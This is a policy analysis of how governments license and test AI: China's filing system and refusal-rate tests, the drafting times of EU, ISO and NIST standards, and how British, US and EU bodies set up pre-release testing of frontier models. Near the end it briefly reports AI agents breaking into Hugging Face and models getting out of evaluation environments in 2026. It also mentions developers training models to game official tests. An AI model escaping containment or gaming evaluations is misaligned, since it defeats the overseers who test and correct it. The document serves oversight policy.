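The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, started with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. It published draft rules in August 2021, and the final version, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), took effect on March 1, 2022. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilize people had to file basic information within ten working days of launching a service. On August 12, 2022, the CAC published its first list, with 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*.

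The second set of rules covered "deep synthesis," meaning AI that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. The CAC and two ministries signed them on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered chatbots, but their drafters had been thinking of faked videos, and the CAC soon decided it needed a third set.

China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. The final version came out in July and took effect on August 15. On July 31, one leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked permits that the store thought the deep-synthesis rules required, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). On August 31, 16 days after the measures took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public with the government's approval.

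| Rules | Draft published | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 27, 2021 | March 1, 2022 | 6 months |
| Deep synthesis | January 28, 2022 | January 10, 2023 | 11½ months |
| Generative AI | April 11, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | 4 months |

An urgent US rule would need nine to twelve months for the same stretch, so the deep-synthesis rules were no faster than that.

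### What a company has to do

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public normally files twice, once for the algorithm and once for the generative AI service. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure:

1. The company registers itself on the CAC's website and then files its algorithm. It submits a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment and a summary for publication.
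2. It asks the provincial cyberspace office for the generative AI filing form.
3. It tests its own model and assembles the documents. These include a security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for the people who label its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It gives officials test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without, so that they can see what the model produces unfiltered.
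5. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again.
6. The CAC in Beijing reviews the documents and the model a second time. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start the generative AI filing again.

If an app only calls a model that already has a filing number, it goes through a simpler registration with the local office and needs no security assessment.

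The test questions follow a national standard. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the current version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Under this standard, a company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers sample 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. The limit on refusing acceptable questions keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses every question about Chinese history or politics.

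The standard is formally voluntary, but its scores are closer to a minimum. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports in the explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that provincial offices often ask for more. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and refusing at least 97% of those that should be refused.

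The best figure for the waiting time is two months, which Beijing's city government gave as the average in February 2026, after it began guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). This may be optimistic for the rest of the country, because Beijing was promoting its own service and handles far more filings than most provinces. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

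### A filing that works as a license

The procedure's Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Chinese governments keep such records for building projects, published books and the colors of cars, and they distinguish these filings from licenses. Under the generative AI measures, companies use the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, which allowed them to file after launch.

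In practice, officials made companies wait, accepting a filing only once they considered the model safe enough, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reached nearly the opposite view, citing lawyers who had observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local office.

For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process in 2024. They described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality. The generative AI filing, which ran alongside it, involved repeated rounds of official testing, and a public chatbot could not launch until officials were satisfied. That filing is in effect a license to release a model, at least for services aimed at the public.

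Unlike with most licenses, officials running the filing process rarely have to refuse anyone. A company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again, and the government publishes only the successful filings. The CAC therefore doesn't have to justify refusals, but outsiders have no rejection rate by which to judge how strict the review is. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have planned a public service.

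### Growth since 2023

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the generative AI filing, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total reached 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official count is 1,245, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

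| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | Not published |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, 133 services completed a filing, or about two a day. Only a few of them can be frontier models, because few Chinese companies train any. A frontier licensing office would receive far fewer applications, but each would need much more work.

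The CAC has struggled with the volume. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering requiring the full review only for riskier models. The CAC already polices a market much larger than the registry. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

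Regulators have kept adding rules. On April 2, 2026, ten departments issued measures on the ethics review of AI research, with immediate effect. On April 10, five departments issued measures on AI that imitates a human companion, which took effect on July 15. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Han Kun, describes both sets of measures, along with draft rules on digital humans. By the end of October, the registry included a service with humanlike interaction and several services that run on phones.

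A national AI law is coming much more slowly than agency rules on AI, which China has written in months. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reported that the government was already preparing to draft a national law. By July 2026, the legislature had still not produced a general AI statute, and the government's planning agency was still promising to speed up the legislation.

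### Why it was fast

The CAC didn't need a new statute, because the 2022 rules rest on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information that China had already passed. The CAC also already had staff, money and authority over online services, and Chinese companies were used to its demands because it had supervised their content for years. A US agency would first need Congress to give it the power to withhold permission.

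Drafting was short, but it took longer than the dates of the published drafts suggest. State media were criticizing recommendation algorithms by 2017, and in December 2020 the Communist Party's leadership called for measures on algorithms and deepfakes. The first rules took effect about 15 months later. Sheehan found that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and that other ministries comment before and after the public does. Officials produced the generative AI measures more quickly because they reused the registry and much of the earlier text.

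Public comments still helped loosen the rules. The April 2023 draft would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate," which no chatbot developer could have guaranteed. The final version required effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and internal use, as The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains.

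Courts also did little to slow the CAC. A Chinese company can challenge an official decision against it, but a court can't strike down a national ministry's rule. The CAC could therefore skip the months that US agencies spend answering objections. A regulator subject to court review could save this time only by giving up some of the protection that review provides.

The CAC also had offices in every province, and it addressed its instructions to all of them when it began a campaign on algorithms in April 2022 (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action*, 2022). These offices now receive the generative AI filings and do the first review. Officials did not need to be AI experts to start. In early meetings with ByteDance, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors, according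 to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the model tests to other organizations.

The CAC began reviewing models before it had a written standard to test them against. A standards committee published its first draft on October 11, 2023, eight weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. The final version is dated February 29, 2024 (CSET, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). By then, at least 64 services had completed a filing. The national standard that followed took effect in November 2025, more than two years after the measures did.

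In the meantime, officials and companies worked out case by case what was acceptable. Bit Wise's sources complained that the procedure kept changing, so companies could learn little from each other's experience. A US agency that held back a model without published criteria would risk losing in court, though it could run trial reviews while it wrote the criteria.

### Content review and dangerous capabilities

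The standard lists 31 risks that the system is meant to address. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. None covers the risk that a model could evade human control or help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The 2024 version told companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and chemical and biological weapons, but it set no tests for them. The draft of the national standard dropped that passage.

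The method also suits testing content better than testing capabilities. A tester asks a question and checks whether the answer is acceptable. The standard does not require testers to try hard to get around the model's safeguards or to see what the model can do with tools. Officials also run their own tests and have not published what they contain, but the people Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the main concern.

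The system mostly doesn't cover training. Companies have to describe their training data, but they only have to file once they offer a service to the public. A developer could train a much more powerful model and use it internally for a year without filing, whereas the US reporting duty of 2023 would have covered the training run. China's experience is therefore good evidence of how quickly an existing agency can start receiving applications and holding back products, but poor evidence of how long a government needs to learn to inspect a frontier model.

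Some observers think the system could still become a basis for frontier safety review. Sheehan called the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can reuse it for each new regulation and gain experience as they go. Bit Wise pointed out that a government able to keep a chatbot offline over its political answers could use the same power against a model with dangerous capabilities. China already has access to models before release, including without their filters, and companies are used to waiting for a decision, so it would not have to set up either practice during an emergency.

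The record since 2022 supports the administrative part of this argument. The registry has expanded to cover chatbots, phone models and AI companions without a new agency or statute. Adding questions about weapons to the test would require one revision of the standard, and sorting models by risk would let officials spend more time on the riskiest few.

But evaluators would need experts in biology and computer security and weeks with each model, not just a list of questions and a few thousand automated answers. The CAC would also need authority over models that companies keep for their own use, which the 2023 measures exempt. Sheehan expected the CAC's leading role to become less secure as regulation moved beyond online content. The work might therefore go to another ministry, which would have to build its own relationship with the developers.

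## Writing technical standards for evaluation and risk management

China approved its first chatbots before it had written a standard for testing them. A regulator that has to defend its decisions in court needs a standard earlier, so that it can show why it refused a license and that it treated other developers the same way. The main AI standards and guidelines so far took between nine months and almost three and a half years to write. Most deal with how a developer should manage risk, and none sets the level of danger at which a government should refuse to license a frontier model.

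### What a standard adds to a license

A technical standard is a written set of requirements or methods that different people can apply with roughly the same result. Suppose a licensing law forbids the release of any model that would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. To apply it, an official has to know what counts as serious help, how testers should measure it, what result is too high and what records the developer must keep. Without written answers, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same model, and a developer whose model was rejected could plausibly call the decision arbitrary.

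Management standards cover a developer's routines, such as who approves a release and how staff record incidents. Measurement standards cover how to run a test and report the uncertainty in its results. A licensing office also needs thresholds, meaning the test results at which it refuses a license. Setting a threshold requires both reliable measurement and a political judgment about acceptable risk.

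EU law gives standards an unusually strong role. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonized standard, an AI system that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it must itself show that the method is good enough.

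A US agency can make a standard binding by citing it in a rule. The citation covers only one edition, so the agency needs another rulemaking to adopt the next one. The agency can also publish guidance that accepts the standard as one way to comply. Guidance is easier to update but doesn't require anyone to use the standard.

A licensing system needs a published standard, because a court can't easily check whether officials applied a secret one fairly. The White House's August framework is still unpublished, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

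### How a standards body reaches consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, usually takes about three years from proposal to publication:

1. National members vote on whether to start the project, which takes up to 12 weeks.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it, often several times.
3. All national members comment and vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
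4. The working group answers the comments. If it makes technical changes, members vote again over eight weeks.
5. ISO publishes the standard.

The votes take at most 32 weeks, or a little over seven months. Most of the remaining time goes into writing and negotiation. Consensus in a standards body requires that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point, though it doesn't require unanimity. A large company or a single country can therefore prolong the work by continuing to object. The experts who have to deal with every comment are mostly volunteers with other jobs.

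ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023 after roughly three years of work. The EU still had to write its own quality management standard because that standard centers on an organization's goals, while the AI Act is about the risks that a product poses to people.

### The EU's late standards

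The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the request but missed the deadline of April 2025, and the Commission moved it to August 2026, when the duties on high-risk AI systems were due to begin. These are systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as hiring software.

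The joint committee's secretariat explained the delay to national officials in a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Many participants had never drafted a standard. The work was also slowed by wide participation, with companies, researchers, consumer groups and other nonprofits from more than 20 countries. The European Ombudsman still received a complaint about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it.

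In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency measure that let the committee skip the final vote on a draft if national members supported it at the public consultation, called the enquiry. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves a few months, but it means publishing a standard with known flaws.

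The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, went to enquiry soon afterward. iTeh Standards' catalog entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on June 11, 2026, so the committee apparently didn't skip that step. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12 and it gained legal effect on October 14.

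The whole process took 41 months. The committee needed about 30 months to produce a draft fit for public consultation, then about eight for the enquiry, revisions and vote. The European Commission took the last three months. Its *General FAQ* explains that it checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before listing it in the Official Journal. Removing a vote therefore couldn't have saved enough time to meet the original deadline.

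Other standards are further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached the enquiry only in May 2026. If it moves at the pace of EN 18286, it would gain legal effect in spring 2027. According to a 2026 fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee had published 18 standards and was developing 35 more. The 18 include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

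The late standards were a main reason the EU postponed some of the Act's deadlines, though many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

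CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission had proposed a more flexible delay, in which the duties would have started six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The final law made those dates fixed, so companies can now plan around them, but finishing the standards early would no longer bring the duties forward. A licensing law with no final date would be worse than either version, because companies that wanted to avoid the license could gain by slowing the committee.

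These standards don't cover frontier models as such. If the EU started writing a new set for frontier models in January 2027 and the first took as long as EN 18286, that first standard would gain legal effect in mid-2030.

### NIST's guidelines

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, can write a guideline without getting the participants to agree. Its staff publish a draft, take comments and decide what to change.

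In a law enacted on January 1, 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to develop an AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published it on January 26, 2023, after a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts. The framework gives organizations a common way to identify, measure and manage AI risks, but lets them decide how much risk to accept. A licensing office could use it to find careless management, but not to decide whether a well-run company's model is too dangerous.

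NIST wrote a supplement on generative AI much faster. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and CIO Dive reported that the draft, released six months later, offered developers 400 ways to manage risks and drew on a working group of 2,500 members. NIST issued the final version on July 26, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). That was 270 days after the order. NIST worked faster partly because it already had the 2023 framework to build on.

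NIST has had less success finishing guidelines on dangerous capabilities and how to test for them.

| NIST document | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | March 2022 | January 2023, after 10 months |
| Generative AI supplement | April 2024 | July 2024, after 3 months |
| Managing misuse risk | July 2024 | None known after 28 months |
| Automated benchmark evaluations | January 2026 | None known after 10 months |
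| General evaluation framework | August 2026 | Comments closed in October 2026 |
| Evaluating uplift | November 2026 | Comments open until February 2027 |

The misuse guideline is the closest to what a frontier licensing office would need. Its second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out in the last month of the Biden administration, and the comment period ended on March 15, 2025, under the next administration. That administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute, which had written the draft. The lack of a known final version may therefore reflect a change in policy more than technical difficulty. The renamed office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, covers voluntary guidelines and helping industry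 develop voluntary standards.

The benchmark guideline covers a narrower subject, tests in which software scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, acknowledged that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge." In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University objected that it focused on accuracy and should also treat reliability as a main goal. A model that performs a dangerous task correctly on one attempt in ten has a low average score, but an attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

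Some of the statistical methods are further developed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can often estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely. A regulator could require such methods now, whatever it later decides to measure.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance when they have help from a model. It is a more direct measure than a benchmark score of whether a model would make an attacker more dangerous, which is the question behind many proposed licenses. NIST released its first draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on November 24, 2026. If the final version follows ten months later, as it did for the Risk Management Framework, it will appear in September 2027.

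The government can move faster when it adapts established practice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It gives developers ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents, including limiting agents' network access, building ways to shut agents down quickly and notifying the government. Most of the ten practices adapt existing cybersecurity practice. The agencies also ask developers to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for future work.

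### The EU code of practice and developers' own frameworks

For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster procedure than formal standardization. Independent experts appointed by the Commission began drafting a code of practice at the end of September 2024. They published three drafts and released the final code on July 10, 2025, just over nine months after they started and about ten weeks late. They took comments from nearly 1,000 participants but didn't need their agreement. They also had a firm reason to finish by August 2, when the duties on general-purpose models began.

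The code has limited legal effect. Developers can rely on it to show that they meet their duties, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonized standard would. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act. The safety chapter leaves developers to define the risks they will accept and justify their choice, so it doesn't set a common threshold.

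A government can avoid most of the drafting by requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, as California does in SB 53. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, long before the law took effect. The law requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they use national and international standards. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

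The drawback of basing licenses on companies' own frameworks is that each company writes the test it has to pass. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A regulator could refuse a cautious company's model while approving a similar one from a company with looser limits. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would reduce this problem.

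### Choosing among the routes

| Route | Time | Legal weight | Who writes it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal consensus | About 3 years for ISO/IEC 42001; 38 months for EN 18286, plus 3 for legal effect | Presumption of conformity in the EU; binding in the US if a rule adopts it | Experts from industry, government, universities and nonprofits | Badly; ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |
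| Government guideline | 9 to 25 months from order to final version | Voluntary unless a rule adopts it | Agency staff, after public comment | Better; the agency can reissue it each year |
| Code with a deadline | 9 months | Signatories can use it to show compliance | Independent experts, after comments | Better; experts can revise it without a new law |
| Developers' frameworks | Little or no government drafting | Enforceable where a statute says so | Each developer | Well, but the developer can also weaken it |

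Formal consensus is too slow for writing a first test of dangerous capabilities. Developers released several generations of frontier models while the European committee worked on its first standard. Consensus makes more sense for subjects that change slowly, such as record-keeping, quality management and the wording of test reports. Agreement across countries would also let a developer prepare one set of documents for several regulators.

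For the rest, a regulator could copy the EU by appointing a small group to write the criteria, with a fixed deadline and wide consultation. It could then publish a new edition each year, as NIST does with some of its documents. NIST (2026) released a draft of the latest dated edition of its guide to attacks on AI systems on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. A short comment period works better for a revision than for a new document because readers only have to study the changes.

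A US agency can avoid a new rulemaking for each edition of a standard by putting the lasting duty in the rule and the current method in guidance. For example, the rule could require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the guidance could describe how to test it. Developers could then propose other methods, which reviewers would have to judge.

### Whether licensing has to wait for the science

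Critics of early licensing argue that nobody can write a sound standard for frontier models until researchers understand what the tests measure. Government evaluators' own guidance has large gaps. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published evaluation practices (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also omits attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of agents that carry out long tasks with tools. A licensing office would depend heavily on all of these.

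Even a well-run test may reveal little about harm outside the laboratory. Abbate and Lekas, of a software industry association, praised NIST's 2024 draft on misuse for recognizing this problem. According to their summary of the draft, it was unclear how a measured capability related to the risk of harm, methods for testing safeguards were new, and evaluators had trouble predicting who would misuse a model. A regulator using a numerical threshold chosen under these conditions could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Once the threshold was in law, developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on the official test.

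Supporters can answer that a regulator doesn't need a settled test for every danger because it can ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen and submit an uplift trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. If the novices with the model did better, the developer would instead have to show that skilled testers couldn't get around its safeguards. A reviewer looks for the weakest step in the argument and can refuse the license if the evidence doesn't support that step.

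Belfield suggests that the risk assessments he proposes for large training runs could be safety cases, which nuclear regulators already require. A regulator could then begin before finishing its test standards, though Belfield expects the assessments to use standards from NIST and the European bodies as they become available.

A safety case moves much of the difficulty from the people who write standards to those who review applications. It can also look thorough but be wrong. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been completed the year before. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed serious fire hazards. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake, and a new licensing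 office might not have the experience to notice.

Provisional criteria can make safety cases easier to judge. A regulator could list the dangers every application must address, require tests by someone outside the company and refuse any application with missing evidence. It could also compare a new model with those already on the market, which is easier than estimating the absolute chance of a catastrophe. However, if each model were allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase over several years could be large, so the regulator would need to compare new models with a fixed baseline. It would also need to give each criterion an expiry date so that it didn't become permanent by default.

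This reply to the critics is convincing for a temporary system that can refuse applications with obvious gaps. It is weaker for a permanent system that has to distinguish between two well-documented models, because that decision depends on measurements that don't yet exist.

### Procedure and missing knowledge

A government could probably produce management requirements for a license in three to six months by adapting the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code. Most of the work would be choosing among existing texts and taking comments. A deadline, a chair with the power to settle disputes, and money for full-time drafters would all help.

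Measurement guidelines would take longer, perhaps nine to 12 months for each type of test, if researchers already had a method that worked. NIST's record suggests that the comment period is a small part of that time. The benchmark draft was open for comment for 60 days, but it had no known final version more than eight months after comments closed. More staff could work on several guidelines at once.

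Thresholds have no comparable schedule. Officials could choose a provisional limit in weeks, but they can't show that it is the right one until researchers have better evidence of how test results relate to real harm. Some of that evidence takes time to collect, as in trials where people attempt difficult laboratory work with and without a model. A stronger model can also make the results outdated before researchers publish them. Shortening the votes and comment periods would not speed up the trials or keep their results current.

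## Building a working test procedure for frontier models

A government can start testing unreleased models within about eight months of setting up a team, as Britain did in 2023 and 2024. Turning such tests into grounds for refusing a license takes much longer. By late 2026 no government was known to have published a pass mark for a dangerous capability, and evaluators had trouble telling whether a model behaved the same way in tests as in use.

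### What the routine consists of

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing body published in October 2024, describes most of the routine. A licensing office would need six things:

1. An access agreement gives evaluators the version the developer plans to release and another without safeguards, since a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Evaluators also want to retrain the model, talk to the engineers who know it best and have a guarantee that the developer won't log their tests.
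2. Secure computing protects the model, the developer's trade secrets and any dangerous methods the evaluators discover. The UK institute gives every company and every test exercise a code name and limits information to staff who need it.
3. Test suites cover each risk separately. Automated questions and tasks give a quick reading, and specialists then probe the model by hand. In many cyber tests an AI agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, which makes scoring automatic.
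4. Human baselines, some of them from uplift studies, show whether a given score is typical of a novice or an expert.
5. A reporting format fixes the methods, the scoring and the kinds of claims the report may make. The UK institute drafts and approves all this before it gets the model, so that evaluators can start running tests on the first day.
6. A decision rule specifies in advance which results lead to a license, to more testing or to a refusal.

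The UK institute had begun work on capability thresholds in 2024 but had not set them, and it considered the science "too nascent" for evaluators to certify a model as safe.

A decision rule also has to account for chance. Suppose the office refuses any model that can complete more than 20% of expert-level hacking tasks, and a model completes 17 out of 100. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100), or about 7 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 24%. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 20%, the model fails. To pass, it would need to score 17% on a test of just over 600 tasks. If the office has to show that the rate is above 20%, the model passes with the original 100. Legislators or the regulator, not statisticians, have to decide who has the burden of proof.

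### The time allowed for each model

The UK institute's plan had three tiers. Automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, evaluators would test by hand for another one to two weeks. A large jump in capability would lead to full expert testing, possibly with an uplift study, which could take several weeks more. If "several" means three, testing the most worrying models would take at least five weeks, longer than the 30 days in the US framework. The institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working toward.

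Officials also have to decide when testing should start. At the August meeting on the US framework, they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evaluators then test a nearly finished model, but the developer has little time to fix any problems they find. The UK institute considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, though nobody had worked out how similar it would have to be.

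### How long public bodies took

In June 2023, the year Britain announced its Frontier AI Taskforce, the responsible department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute. The taskforce's chair reported in February 2024 that, after almost eight months, the taskforce had recruited 23 technical researchers and begun testing models before release (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Nine companies had agreed to such tests only three months earlier, at the Bletchley Park summit. The institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) and more than 30 by December 2025 (MLex, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*, 2025).

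Britain was fast partly because it skipped the legal work. The prime minister backed the project, more than 20 outside organizations helped build the tests, and developers cooperated voluntarily. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees but still no regulatory power, and developers did not tell it how they trained their models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute. Almost two years later, the AI minister defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

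The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023, took somewhat longer. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In November 2024 it and the UK institute published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By May 2026 the office, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

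The center's experience has not protected it from politics. The June 2026 executive order gave it no role. While the White House was still working on that order, the center was told to take down the announcement of its newest agreements, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Its director left after three months (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). In a job notice that year, NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" for its evaluator posts, yet at the end of September NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's newest name, showed that none of the center's six teams was hiring. The page gives no headcount.

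The EU created the legal power to evaluate models before it wrote the detailed rules for doing so. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission adopted those rules only on July 20, 2026, 13 days before it could begin compulsory evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code and any other access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission sets the time limit case by case and can make the developer switch off logging.

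The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It can also call on a new panel of 60 independent experts, described in ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and the July rules let the Commission appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate competition. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* nonetheless judged the office badly short of resources and found even fewer qualified evaluators outside it. The office says in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it is ready, but it prefers to talk to developers first and use its powers only if that fails. The office does not appear to have published a compulsory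 evaluation yet.

The classified US benchmark had the shortest deadline, 60 days. Axios reported that the accompanying framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House was still settling the roles of NIST and the government's cybersecurity agency more than a week after the deadline. The order's text in the Federal Register limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, a field in which the National Security Agency already had experts.

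| Body | Milestone | Time from start | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | First pre-release tests | Under 8 months | 23 new researchers then; about 100 employees in 2026 |
| US institute | First published pre-release evaluation | 12 months | Not published |
| EU AI Office | Power to compel access | 24 months from the AI Act's entry into force | Over 40 in the safety unit |
| US agencies | Framework for classified tests | 2 months, by the White House's account | Not published |

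These cases suggest that a new licensing office would need eight to 12 months before it could run credible cyber and biology tests. An existing institute might need only three to six months after gaining legal power, since the British and American teams both began testing about three months after reaching an agreement with developers. The UK institute has also published its testing software and dozens of evaluations, which a new office could reuse.

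Secure facilities could take longer to build than the tests. Models entered outside systems during several evaluations in 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR in August, Anthropic in September and the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, so the schedule has to include time to build a secure place to test. Evaluators need to give a hacking agent realistic targets, keep it from reaching real ones and watch it while it works. On October 1, the UK institute described changes to its test environment and the work that remained in *Updates on AISI's work*. If an experienced team is still rebuilding its facilities, a new one should probably allow six to 12 months and begin before it hires most of its testers.

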